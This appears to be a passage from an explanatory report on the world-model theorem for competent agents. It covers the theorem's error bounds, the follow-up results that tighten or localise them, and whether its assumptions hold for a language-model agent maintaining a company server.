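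AISI sees "a significant gap between typical training setups and their theoretical models". For example, researchers do not know whether the noise from training on small batches of data is essential or merely convenient, or why some learning rates and batch sizes work better than others. AISI would accept either a good theory of such practices or reasonable assurance that the missing knowledge does not matter. Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about the future, but they also write that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning.

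### Assuming competence instead of a class

The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues avoids the problem because it assumes nothing about the agent's hypotheses or priors. It assumes only that the agent is competent, with a shortfall of at most $\delta$ on goals of up to $n$ sub-goals. An observer can then estimate a transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices with an error of at most $\sqrt{2P(1-P)/((n-1)(1-\delta))}$.

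The theorem differs from older results that attribute beliefs to agents. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. But those beliefs may be false, and Richens and colleagues point out that one can fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem recovers the true probabilities, which is possible only because the agent is competent in the real environment.

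The bound is weak for rare events. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting a database. For an agent with $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error can be 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. The agent may therefore treat the corruption as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's condition. Goals would need more than 2,200 sub-goals to bring the error bound below the true probability.

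Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. Suppose a software test passes with probability 0.3 each time it runs, and an optimal agent can choose either one pass or several failures in a row as its goal. The agent prefers three failures, which have a probability of 0.343, to one pass, but it prefers one pass to four failures, which have a probability of 0.240. From these two choices, an observer can conclude that the test passes with a probability between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer goals of this type, the error shrinks roughly like $(\log n)/n$, faster than the original bound.

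Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that violate the competence condition. They trained the agents on experience from random actions in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This is encouraging, although these environments are far simpler than the internet.

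### The assumptions and a language-model agent

Suppose a language-model agent maintains software on a company's server. The original theorem makes these assumptions:

- *The next state depends only on the present state and the action.* This can hold if the state includes everything relevant, such as the disk, the network and what the other users intend.
- *The number of states is finite.* A disk of one gigabyte has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents. This is finite, but the goals in the proof require the agent to return to the same state many times. If the state includes the date, no state ever recurs.
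- *Every state is reachable from every other.* The agent cannot unsend an email.
- *The transition probabilities never change.* Software updates change them, and so do colleagues who adapt to the agent.
- *There are at least two actions.* This one holds.
- *The agent observes the whole state.* It sees only the output of its tools.
- *The agent is deterministic.* Language models usually sample their outputs.

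Cifuentes removes the last two, but his treatment of hidden states is less useful here than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve one without noticing. In the proof, acting at random after the first move is optimal, because there is no deadline and a random agent eventually reaches every state. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if speed matters, as it does for an agent limited to 200 tool calls.

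Developers could meet most of the other conditions in a sandbox. An agent that can restore a virtual machine from a saved copy can return to the same state as often as needed, so no mistake is permanent. Testers can also describe the machine coarsely, for instance by which of ten tests currently pass, which gives 1,024 states. This works only if the description is enough to predict what happens next. The recovered model would describe the sandbox, not the company's server.

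Competence is the hardest condition to meet. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent is not optimal and bases each action only on the goal and the current state, its failure rate will exceed any fixed bound below 1 at some goal depth. Errors can compound across sub-goals. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one sub-goal does only about half as well as possible on a goal that repeats it 69 times. The proof does not cover language-model agents, which also use their history, but their errors can compound in the same way.

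Lu and colleagues therefore replace the general guarantee with one for single transitions. An agent that does well on goals that depend on one particular transition must have an accurate estimate of it, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. Their error bound is

$$|\hat P-P|\le\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=10$, this gives 0.09, compared with 0.25 from the original bound. But the new bound never falls below 0.03 for the same $P$ and $\delta$, however deep the goals are, so the original bound is better beyond a depth of about 530. The certification procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent only in an environment that the tester already understands.

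Partial models suit language-model agents better than complete ones. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that an agent that can achieve a set of intentions stated in language must have a model of the transitions involved. An *affordance* is a situation in which an action has roughly its intended result, such as picking up a block within the robot's reach. In robot experiments, language models that considered only such actions earned higher rewards than ones that tried to model everything. But in one test with a perfect simulator and a limited search, the robot still failed because of mistakes about which actions were possible.

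Researchers sometimes cite the world-model theorem more broadly than its assumptions allow. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate the environments of other agents, presents it as proof that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. The theorem establishes this for environments like the sandbox, but the claim is still a reasonable conjecture for an open server or the web.

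The term "world model" adds to the confusion, since, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of model. The theorem concerns the probability of each result of an action. A language model can produce a realistic server log without having learned these probabilities. For example, people may mostly post logs after fixing a problem, so "service running" usually follows "restart the service" in the training text. On a broken server, the same command may fail.

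Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows that an agent's policy contains the information in an accurate world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also does not show which goals an agent would pursue if nobody gave it any, or guarantee that the agent understands causes within a single step. For example, if a server's temperature and fan speed always rise together, an agent can achieve every goal on that server without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once someone replaces the fan.

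The assumption of competence also depends on the unknown inductive bias. Testers can measure how often an agent achieves the goals they test it on. An agent that has achieved 1,000 of them may have learned a general skill, or a rule that happens to work for those 1,000, just as two functions fit the seven examples of three bits. Its competence at the next goal depends on which of these it learned, and the theorem does not determine that.
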